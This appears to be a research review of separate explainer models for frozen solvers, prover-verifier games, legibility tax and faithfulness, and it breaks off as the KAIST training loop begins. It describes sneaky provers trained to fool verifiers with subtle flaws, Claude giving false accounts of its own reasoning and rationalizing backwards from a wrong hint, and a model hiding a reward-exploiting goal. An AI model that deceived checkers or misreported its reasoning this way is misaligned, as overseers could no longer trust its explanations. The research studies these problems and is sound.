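# Training a separate model to explain an unconstrained solver's answers

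## What an explanation of an answer can be for

Language models that solve hard problems usually write out their working before they give an answer. People who read that working to decide whether to trust the answer often cannot follow it. Developers can train a model to write more clearly, but training one model for both clarity and correctness can make it less accurate. One proposed remedy is to train one model, the *solver*, only to answer correctly, and then leave it unchanged. Developers then train a second model, the *explainer*, to explain the solver's answers to a reader or a checker.

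How well a separate explainer works depends on whether the reader wants to check that the answer is right or learn how the solver arrived at it. An explanation can be excellent for checking an answer and still misdescribe how the solver reached it, so evidence that an explainer is good for one purpose is not evidence that it is good for the other.

### Training on final answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its *chain of thought*. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

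In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero at the Chinese company DeepSeek with an unusually simple reward. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right labels, but the content of the reasoning was not itself rewarded. The researchers skipped the usual preliminary stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

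When training rewards only the final answer, a tidy derivation and a heap of fragments earn the same reward if both end in the right answer, so training does not favour the derivation. If the fragments end in the right answer slightly more often, training favours the fragments. Any readability that remains comes mostly from before this training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found signs of this when they trained a small open model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the answer from each chain of thought and asked a second model to work it out from what remained, once with the question in view and once without. They counted the chain as sufficient if the two replies matched. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks, and the tasks with clear chains at the end tended to be the ones that had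 them at the start.

Developers can also train a model directly for readability, at some loss of performance. Guo and colleagues later added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which slightly lowered performance. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, scored a little higher than R1-Zero on the American contest and clearly lower on a Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%), but so much else had changed between the two models that neither comparison isolates the effect of training for readability. The accuracy a model loses when it is trained for legibility as well as correctness is called the *legibility tax*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured it at OpenAI on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

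### Checking an answer

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow a solution and spot its errors. It depends on the reader, and researchers' measures of it do not obviously agree. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that the solution "the answer is 5" is as short and uncluttered as possible but shows no work. They test legibility by giving a weaker model the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recording how often the weaker model can finish the problem. Accuracy appeared to be a poor guide to legibility among the 12 open models they compared. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the next most accurate, came first.

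The formal counterpart of legibility is *checkability*, which requires a *verifier*, the weaker model or person who judges whether a solution is correct. For example, the verifier for the sum 36 + 59 could be a child who can add single digits reliably but cannot yet do a longer sum alone.

One solver writes, "6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The answer is 95." The child can check both small sums and accepts the answer.

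Another writes: "Sixty-ish and 36, low nineties, 6 with 9 gives 5, not 85, so 95." The answer is just as correct, but the child can't tell and rejects it.

A third writes: "Round 59 up to 60. 36 + 60 is 96. Rounding changed the sum by 1, so put the 1 back: 97." Both additions are right, but the last step should subtract 1, not add it. A child who checks only the additions will accept 97.

*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts the explanations of correct answers. The child's rejection of the muddled 95 is a failure of completeness. *Soundness* means that no explanation can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, so the child who accepts 97 is not sound. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. To get both here, the child can accept only sums laid out in columns, and check every column and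 every carry. A wrong total must then contain a wrong column, which the child will catch, and an explainer who always writes correct columns will always be accepted.

In OpenAI's paper, Kirchner and colleagues defined completeness so that the model being checked had to be correct every time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) relaxes this slightly, requiring only that the verifier accept when the answer is right. This definition better suits a system with a separate solver and explainer, because an explainer that keeps the solver's answers also keeps its mistakes, and the verifier should reject those.

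Nobody expects a neural network or a person to meet either standard perfectly, so experimenters measure how often the verifier accepts honest correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones that another model has written to deceive it. The reliability of the second measurement depends on how strong the attempts at deception are, because a verifier that has withstood a few thousand steps of one attack may still fail against a different one.

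### Reporting how the solver got there

Philosophers of science had a version of this distinction before language models existed. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that actual thinking is vague, wanders, and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He used the term *rational reconstruction* for the logical substitute that people present to others, such as a mathematician's published proof. He also introduced the terms *context of discovery*, for finding a result, and *context of justification*, for defending it before others. On this view, a justification isn't flawed just because nobody actually thought that way. But Reichenbach still required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking to some degree, which a verifier that checks sums does not require.

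Kirchner and colleagues make much the same distinction for AI. In their usage, explainability concerns an account of the model's reasoning, good or bad, while legibility concerns whether someone can verify the solution, regardless of how the model reasoned. They note that either is possible without the other.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. They found two sets of internal signals working in parallel. One produced a rough total, near 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

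That reply is an excellent proof, which the child with the column rule would accept at once, but it is a false report of how the model got the answer. An accurate report ("about 92, and it ends in 5") would be a worse proof, since the child would have to take "about 92" on trust. According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in human writing, but learned to do sums by whatever means training produced. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it recovers only part of the mechanism. Still, they found the same signals when they traced the 95 in the longer conversation that included the question about method.

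Two terms distinguish these cases. *Answer agreement* means that the explanation ends in the same answer as the solver's. *Process faithfulness* means that the explanation truthfully reports what led the solver to its answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 has answer agreement but lacks process faithfulness. The word "faithfulness" on its own is ambiguous, because Kim and Lee use it for answer agreement alone. Answer agreement also doesn't make an answer right, since an explanation ending in 97 agrees with a solver that wrongly answered 97.

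A *post-hoc rationalization* is a justification composed to fit an answer already fixed, regardless of what produced that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research paper, describes an example. Researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and an incorrect hint about the result. By tracing the model's computation, they found that it worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead there. The mathematics was bad, but the written explanation read like an ordinary forward calculation. An argument composed afterwards can also be valid, as the column addition was, and a careful verifier can tell a valid argument from an invalid one without knowing when it was composed.

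### When a true report matters

When a sound verifier checks a single proof, process faithfulness hardly matters. If every column of the sum checks, 95 is the answer, whether the solver carried a 1 or guessed. Kirchner and colleagues go further, arguing that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. That seems right when there is something to verify, but many questions people ask models have no proof to inspect, and for others the reader cares about what the model will do next.

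*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on the second of these concerns. A faithful explanation should make its reader better at predicting how the model will answer similar questions. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered that the vehicle should continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it answered that the vehicle should swerve. Plenty of people would accept the stated principle as a justification, but anyone who used it to predict the model's second answer would have been wrong.

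The other case is detecting bad motives. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated scorers used in training. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found traces of it in the model's internal signals. A solver with a hidden goal could choose whichever of several defensible answers serves that goal, and a verifier could check the supporting argument line by line and find nothing wrong.

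### What the explainer gets to see

The case for a separate explainer is that a solver can use whatever working gets it to the answer if its reward never depends on how readable its chain of thought is. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the solver from the explainer as future work, both for accuracy and because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions. Systems that follow or resemble this idea differ mainly in what they give the explainer.

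At minimum, an explainer receives the problem and the solver's answer. With only these, it must find its own argument. That argument may be sound and easy to check, but it carries no information about how this particular solver works beyond the answer itself. If it matches the solver's reasoning, that is either by chance or because the two models are similar. Mayne and colleagues offer some evidence that information is lost this way. They tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions drawn mostly from tables of data about patients, employees and the like. A model's own explanations improved an observer's predictions of its behaviour, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

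An explainer can also receive the solver's written reasoning. An explainer that rewrites this material is a *translator*, and Kim and Lee trained one on the output of a fixed solver. A translator has far more to work with, and it can keep the solver's steps where they are good. But even if it preserves every step, it can reveal the solver's process only as far as the chain of thought reflected that process. Yu and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short at successive points, forcing an immediate answer, and comparing it with the answer after the full chain. By the end of training, the cuts made almost no difference on 18 of their 40 tasks. They conclude that on such tasks the model had effectively decided before it wrote anything. However, their models were small and the puzzles often needed no written reasoning, and the chains came to matter more where training raised accuracy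 by more than 50 points.

Finally, the explainer can receive the solver's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it produces each token. Only the activations could have revealed the rough total near 92, because the model wrote nothing down before it answered. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, which is the practical argument for training a model to interpret activations. Such a model's explanations are harder to check than a translator's proof, because a reader can compare the proof with the solver's text line by line but cannot tell whether an English sentence is true by looking at several thousand numbers.

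## OpenAI's 2024 experiment, where the accuracy cost was measured

The proposal to split the solver from the explainer came out of an experiment in which one model did both jobs. Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could check. People also found its solutions easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a version trained only for correctness.

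### Where the game came from

The method is called a *prover-verifier game*. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. Complexity theorists often treat a proof as an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both roles and had them learn how to prove and how to check.

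The problems had yes-or-no answers. Training rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, whether or not that was correct. The prover therefore learns to supply good evidence when the true answer is yes and to deceive the verifier when it is no, while the verifier learns to resist deception.

One test used a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares with a small plus sign hidden in it. The verifier had to report the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the grid, and the prover could suggest where to look. After training, the prover pointed at the plus if its colour was the one the prover was arguing for, and otherwise at whatever patch looked most convincing. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and the verifier still accepted no false claims. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative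 prover accepted every false claim under the same attack.

The outcome of the game depends on which player is the *leader*, who commits to a strategy first, and which is the *follower*, who then picks the best reply. The leader chooses with that reply in mind. Anil and colleagues proved that the game reliably leads to good checking if the verifier leads and commits to its strategy before it sees the particular problem. If the prover led instead, the verifier could exploit anything in the prover's fixed strategy that gave away the true answer, so the prover would do best to send messages that carry no information. A verifier that leads can commit to a strict rule, such as accepting only if there really is a plus of the right colour at the spot the prover points to. The prover's best reply is then honest evidence, whenever it exists. If the two choose simultaneously, they can also get stuck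 with a verifier that ignores the prover and a prover that has no reason to send anything useful.

### How OpenAI's version worked

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to problems with many possible answers and to solutions in ordinary prose. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely its final answer is to be right. The same prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the *helpful* role, it should solve the problem correctly. In the *sneaky* role, it should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing the flaw out.

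To state the two models' aims exactly, let v be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A loss l(v, c) is zero when v equals c and positive otherwise. The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ × (average of l(v, c) over helpful solutions) − ½ × (average of l(v, c) over sneaky solutions)

so the verifier does best by giving every correct solution 1 and every wrong one 0, whichever role produced it. For the prover, let q be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The prover's utility is

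R_P = ½ × (average of r(v, q) over helpful solutions) + ½ × (average of r(v, q) over sneaky solutions)

where r is a reward that meets two conditions. A solution that suits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is. Among solutions that suit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

The researchers proved that, when the verifier leads, the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. A perfect verifier has zero loss, so a leading verifier must also have zero loss at equilibrium. If some wrong solution still scored above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution to any problem, which no real model can do, so the theorem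 motivates the design but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

The researchers alternated between training the prover and training the verifier, using a different half of the data for each. The data combined a public collection of grade-school word problems with known answers and 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had generated. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had already been lightly trained on mathematics written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

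In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then fixed the verifier and trained the prover in both its helpful and sneaky roles by reinforcement learning. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, and added the new solutions to the verifier's examples for the next round. They reset both models to their original weights each time, so only the examples accumulated. The verifier "leads" in the loose sense that its scoring is fixed in each round before the prover is trained to respond to it as well as possible.

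OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the deceptions developed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get 15, then multiplied by 5 again to get 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to catch the mistake.

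The reward that worked best in practice broke one of the theory's conditions. It gave a flat penalty to any solution that convinced the verifier less than average, even if the solution suited the prover's role. When the researchers gave the role priority, as the theory requires, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles. A very small classifier could tell their solutions apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier was learning to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the mathematics.

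### What happened to accuracy and legibility

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same starting model for correct answers alone. It became good at the problems, but it began solving each one in several ways within a single response. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible, although its final answers were still right.

To measure legibility, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model and made 15,983 judgements. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were slower on solutions from the model trained only for correctness and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where readers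 most need to be able to check the solution.

The game avoided this loss. Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they judged them as well as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also solved more problems than the starting model, but its improvement was only half that of the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee later gave the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training. If both accounts are right, the starting model solved about 40%.

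The name "legibility tax" for this gap adapts an older term. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defined a performance tax as the ability a model loses when developers align it (make it behave as people intend). Leike, who also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, suggested measuring the tax by how much extra computation the model needs to regain the lost performance. Kirchner and colleagues reported their tax only as lost accuracy, so a developer cannot tell from their results whether a few extra attempts per problem would have recovered the missing 20 points.

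The evidence about people is much better for completeness than for soundness. The main study used solutions from models trained to give correct answers, and only a pilot study included the sneaky prover's solutions. Contractors got worse at judging those solutions as the rounds went on, which suggests that the game also trains a model to deceive people. However, the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The main study also limited people to 45 seconds per solution, and someone with ten minutes might understand a solution that they could not.

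### How strong the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers ranging from a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power to the same amount. Training went similarly for those between about a thousandth and a sixtieth, though the larger ones were harder to fool. After the initial round, none of the fresh attackers trained against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Some attackers still fooled verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size for several more rounds.

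The method failed at both extremes of verifier size. With the smallest verifier, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that was hard to read. On the problem about Shawna's father, it wrote many sentences about defining useful notations before concluding that someone had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

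The researchers suspect that the smallest verifier could not check the work, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They also acknowledge that badly chosen training settings could explain both failures. A strong verifier may also follow untidy solutions, in which case training would do little to make the prover write clearly.

The small model was a substitute for the people the researchers wanted to help. The researchers were surprised that making answers clear to a small model made them clearer to people at all. A model size that works for school arithmetic may not work for harder subjects.

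### Why one model might pay for doing both

A likely reason for the loss of accuracy is that the prover had no separate place to reason before writing its solution. A language model computes partly by writing, because each token it produces becomes input for the next. Kirchner and colleagues prompted the prover to give an explained solution immediately, so it had to work out its answer in the same text that had to convince the verifier. Redoing a calculation or correcting a mistake may help the model reach the right answer but make the solution less convincing. The model trained only for correctness wrote repetitive solutions, which its training did not penalize.

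Some of the gap may have had causes other than legibility. The helpful and sneaky provers shared one set of weights, and the researchers think this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round. Correct solutions also received the flat penalty if they were unconvincing. Each round of the game stopped once the sneaky prover had caught up, while correctness training ran for a fixed number of steps. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of legibility itself.

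The researchers acknowledged that training the chain of thought to be legible might have limited the prover's accuracy, and that their estimate of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". They proposed a separate explainer, which they called a translation model, partly to avoid this loss of accuracy and partly because training pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intentions.

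A single model could get part of the same benefit by thinking privately before it writes its proof. Kim and Lee, who reproduced the accuracy loss with smaller models, suggest testing this because the lack of private reasoning may have been another main cause of the loss. But training such a model to write clear proofs would still change the weights it reasons with, which could lower its accuracy. Training a separate explainer avoids this risk because the solver's weights stay frozen.

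### Later evidence on the trade-off

The 2024 experiment is now old. Its best model solved about 80% of the school problems, while *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) started with a small open model that already solved 89% of problems from the same collection. Many newer models also write a long chain of thought before a separate final answer, so the text they write to solve a problem no longer has to be the text they give as the answer.

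Some evidence suggests that training for correctness makes the chain of thought unreadable in these models too, but a retest has undermined part of it. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words while reasoning, then gave their final answers in coherent prose. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the DeepSeek-R1 test on another company's servers, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, the worst gibberish disappeared, and the model answered more questions correctly. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. A faulty installation of the model probably caused much of the gibberish.

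The 2026 comparison of 12 open models by Roytburg and colleagues is broader, covering 84,396 chains of thought on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models for finishing a problem, with a correlation of −0.39. The comparison does not measure a legibility tax, because the 12 models differed in size, maker and training, and none was included both with and without training for legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were exceptions to the trend. Both were among the four most accurate models, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for usefulness to weaker ones.

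Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models whether a complete chain of thought was correct. In mathematics, the errors that small models reported were more often real when the chain came from a model whose reasoning was easy to continue. In graduate-level science, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think the small models lacked the necessary facts, which clearer writing about the steps would not supply. The study did not test human readers.

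Training for correctness and clarity together does not always reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at a random point, gave the first part to a smaller model, and rewarded the larger model if the smaller one finished correctly. They added this to the usual reward for a correct answer. The resulting model was slightly better at competition mathematics than one trained for correctness alone (77.0% against 76.2%) and clearly better on the school problems (92.0% against 89.4%). This reward is gentler than OpenAI's, because reasoning that helps another model reach the right answer probably also helps the model that wrote it, and no model was trained to deceive the smaller one. The result shows that training can make a model's reasoning more usable to another model without reducing accuracy, but it does not show that people could check the reasoning more easily.

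DeepSeek tested a milder demand for clarity by rewarding a small model for keeping its chain of thought in one language. This slightly lowered the model's coding score but left its mathematics scores about the same, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The clearest later example of lost accuracy comes from formal mathematics. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into working proofs written in Lean, a language in which a proof checker can confirm every step. They trained models to repair the roughly 260,000 broken proofs using the error messages. One version of each model learned to write only the corrected proof, while another learned to write a short explanation of the error and a suggested fix first.

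The open model Qwen3-4B repaired 31.2% of the test proofs on the first try when it had trained only to repair, and 27.4% when it had trained to explain as well. Two larger models that specialise in Lean also did worse with explanations, falling from 36.7% to 34.6% and from 36.9% to 31.9%. Accuracy fell even though the explanation came before the repair and the models could in principle have used it as working. One possible reason is that they were learning to imitate explanations written by another model, DeepSeek-V3, which in most cases had seen the intended correction before writing them.

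Those explanations still helped another model. A DeepSeek model repaired 4% of the proofs when given explanations from Qwen3-4B as it was before training, and 29% when given explanations from the trained version. Wang and colleagues report that 29% was higher than either model achieved alone. Part of the benefit may have come from being told the answer, because the training explanations for the most common type of error contrasted the wrong theorem with the right one. The test measured help with making repairs, not with checking them. The researchers did not examine whether an explanation reflected what had led the model to its repair. They also did not test the arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues proposed, which would have meant giving the more accurate repair-only model's proofs to a separate explainer.

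## The 2026 KAIST system: how the translator is trained

Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built the system that Kirchner and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. They published their paper in February 2026 and revised it that June. They freeze a solver trained only to produce correct answers, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions for a smaller model to check. The translator has to keep the solver's answers, so the system loses accuracy only when the translator turns a right answer into a wrong one.

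### Two translators and a verifier

The translator has two roles, set by its prompt. The *faithful translator* is given the problem and the solver's solution, and writes a clear version that should end in the same answer. The *sneaky translator* is also given the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution that should end in a different answer. The verifier takes the problem and a translation and scores how likely the final answer is to be correct.

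Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer because it would otherwise have to solve the problem itself to know which answer to avoid. The sneaky translator may build on the solver's reasoning or invent a flaw. For example, if the solver adds 36 and 59 and gets 97, the translator can keep that mistake and tidy up the explanation, but if the solver gets 95, the translator has to introduce a mistake.

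The faithful translator is never given the correct answer. Its prompt contains the solver's full text, which Kim and Lee call a scratchpad, and the solver's final answer, already filled into the line that must end the translation, so keeping that answer is close to copying. The prompt also includes the instruction to use "the exact same reasoning and answer as the scratchpad", but training rewards the translator only for matching the answer, not the reasoning.

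### Completeness without correctness

Kirchner and colleagues made correctness part of completeness. Kim and Lee instead make completeness conditional on correctness, so the verifier must give a solution a score of 1 if the solution is correct.

The solver's mistakes then fall under soundness, which requires a score of 0 for every solution with a wrong final answer. Kim and Lee's definition covers any text, whereas the OpenAI definition covered only wrong solutions from provers in the same model family as the helpful one. A verifier that met both conditions would accept the faithful translation exactly when the solver was right, so a user would get the solver's full accuracy and a warning about each error.

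The conditional version sets no minimum accuracy, so a model that is always wrong satisfies it automatically. Accuracy has to come from the solver, and to carry it through to the reader, Kim and Lee separately require the translator's answer to match the solver's.

"Correct" here also refers only to the final answer. A solution that reaches 95 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct, and a complete verifier has to accept it if the translator writes it.

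### The two objectives

Kim and Lee define one quantity for the verifier to maximize and another for the translator. The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | A problem and its correct answer |
| s | The frozen solver's written solution to x |
| z | The faithful translation, written from x and s |
| z′ | The sneaky translation, written from x, s and y |
| v(x, z) | The verifier's score for z, between 0 and 1 |
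| c(x, z) | 1 if z ends in the correct answer, otherwise 0 |
| f(s, z) | 1 if z ends in the same answer as s, otherwise 0 |
| l(v, c) | The verifier's loss: 0 when v equals c, otherwise positive |
| r(v, q) | The translator's reward for a score of v, where q is 1 if the translation suits its role and 0 if it does not |

The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ × average over problems of [ l(v(x, z), c(x, z)) + l(v(x, z′), c(x, z′)) ]

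and the translator's is

R_T = ½ × average over problems of [ r(v(x, z), f(s, z)) + r(v(x, z′), 1 − c(x, z′)) ]

As in the OpenAI game, the verifier does best by judging every answer correctly, and the reward r prioritizes suiting the role over convincing the verifier.

Apart from the extra inputs, these formulas differ from OpenAI's only in using f(s, z) instead of c(x, z), the term that rewarded the helpful prover for being correct. The change matters when the solver is wrong. If s ends in the wrong answer 97, the faithful translation must also end in 97, and R_T is higher the more convincing that translation is. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators are then trained to mislead the verifier into accepting a wrong answer.

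### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 is about the version of the game in which the verifier leads. It states that the verifier and the two translators are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator keeps all of the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound.

One half of the proof assumes these properties and shows that nobody can gain by changing. It supposes that the sneaky translator writes an arbitrary solution with a wrong answer.

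- Where the solver is right, the faithful translation is right too. By completeness it scores 1, so it earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward.
- Where the solver is wrong, the faithful translation is wrong too. By soundness it scores 0 and earns r(0, 1). Rewording it cannot help, because every wrong solution scores 0. Changing the answer would break the role and earn less.
- The sneaky translation also scores 0 and earns r(0, 1). Other wrong solutions would earn the same, and a right one would break the role.
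- The verifier has scored every translation correctly, so its loss is 0 and it has nothing to gain.

The other half starts from an equilibrium and derives the properties. R_V can never exceed 0, and a verifier that judged every possible solution perfectly would reach 0 however the translators replied. A leading verifier could commit to that rule, so R_V must be 0 at equilibrium. Each property then follows by contradiction.

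Suppose completeness failed. Some correct faithful translation would score below 1, which would add to the verifier's loss and push R_V below 0.

Suppose soundness failed, so that some wrong solution w scored above 0 on some problem. If the sneaky translator answered that problem correctly, it could gain by giving a wrong answer. If it answered wrongly, its translation must have scored 0, because the verifier has no loss, so the translator could gain by writing w instead. Either way, it was not giving its best reply.

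Finally, if the faithful translator changed one of the solver's answers, it could increase its reward by keeping the answer instead, because translations that suit its role always receive more reward than those that don't.

The appendix by Kirchner and colleagues states the assumptions behind their version of the theorem, and the KAIST argument depends on similar ones. Every problem must have some chance of coming up and must have at least one right and one wrong solution. The translators must be able to write any solution, and the verifier must be able to adopt any scoring rule, because the second half of the proof requires a perfect judge to be among the possible verifiers.

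Kim and Lee point out that the verifier at equilibrium can be imperfect. It must reject every wrong solution and accept the correct ones that the translator writes, but it may reject correct solutions in other forms. The child who accepts only sums laid out in columns is such a verifier, paired with a translator that always writes columns. The theorem therefore allows the outcome Kim and Lee want.

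### What else satisfies the theorem

The theorem also allows a verifier that ignores the explanation. If the child were replaced by an accountant who adds 36 and 59 unaided and accepts any explanation whose last line reads 95, the accountant would be complete and sound. The faithful translator could then write anything that ends in the solver's answer, even a verbatim copy of the solver's muddled text, and the players would be in equilibrium. The definition of checkability doesn't exclude this either. Kim and Lee call a model checkable if *some* complete and sound verifier exists for it, and if the verifier's ability is unlimited, one exists for every model before any translation.

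Other work on these games does limit the verifier. In their formal setting, Anil and colleagues have the verifier choose from a given set of strategies, such as those that circuits of some maximum size can compute. They also assume that the set contains at least one complete and sound strategy. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which generalizes the prover-verifier game, also starts from a trusted verifier with limited computing power. Kirchner and colleagues describe their verifier as unable to produce solutions without a prover's help, but their theorem doesn't use that limit, and neither does Kim and Lee's, which builds on it.

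The KAIST theorem would be more informative if it similarly limited the verifier to rules too simple to solve the problems, and the proof would change little. Suppose one of those rules rejects every wrong solution and accepts at least one solution for each right answer the solver gives. A leading verifier could still reach a loss of 0 by committing to that rule, and the rest of the proof would hold. Since the verifier couldn't solve the problems itself, it would have to be getting help from the explanation. But showing that a particular small network can learn such a rule is much harder than assuming a perfect judge.

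The theorem also doesn't require a translation to match the solver's reasoning. Suppose the solver added 59 and 36 by rounding 59 up to 60, adding 36 and taking away 1. A translation that adds in columns and carries a 1 has answer agreement, and so does one that describes the rounding. Both are equally "faithful" in Kim and Lee's sense, although only the second matches what the solver wrote. A perfect score on that measure is therefore no evidence of process faithfulness.

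In practice, then, any pressure towards legibility comes from the verifier being a small model that may need help. Kim and Lee's verifier started as Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, and their solver and translators started as Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. The verifier has about a fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but it was not obviously worse at maths. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-1.5B solves 58.5% of GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model in *Llama 2* (2023) solves 14.6%. Correctness training brought the KAIST solver to roughly the level of Qwen2-1.5B, though on a different set of test problems.

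The verifier may therefore have been able to work out many answers itself, although having to give a score without writing out its working probably limited this ability. Giving it final answers without explanations could test this. Its accuracy should fall sharply if it depends on the explanations, and stay about the same if it solves the problems itself.

A weaker verifier is not always better, as the OpenAI experiment had already shown at the extremes of verifier size. Kim and Lee saw little improvement in the solutions' readability in a preliminary attempt with Qwen2-0.5B, which solves 36.5% of GSM8K according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report*.

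### The training loop

The problems come from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K. Kim and Lee used 16,000 of them, half to train the verifier and half to train the solver and the translators.

Kim and Lee trained the solver first, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A program compared the answers symbolically, so different ways of writing the same number matched. For each problem the solver wrote 4 solutions, and the training method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compared each solution's reward with the average reward of the other three. Solutions that scored above that average became more likely. They went through the 8,000 problems up to eight times and did not train the solver further after that.

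The frozen solver next wrote 16 solutions to every problem in both halves, about 256,000 in all. Each solution needed an answer for the translator to agree with. If a solution reached the 2,048-token limit without one, a short piece of text was added to begin a final answer, and the solver had 20 more tokens to complete it.

The solver had already trained on the half of the problems used to train the translators, so it was probably right more often on those than it would be on new ones. If so, the faithful translator saw a smaller share of wrong solutions in training than it would in use. The solver had not trained on the verifier's half.

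Training then proceeded in rounds:

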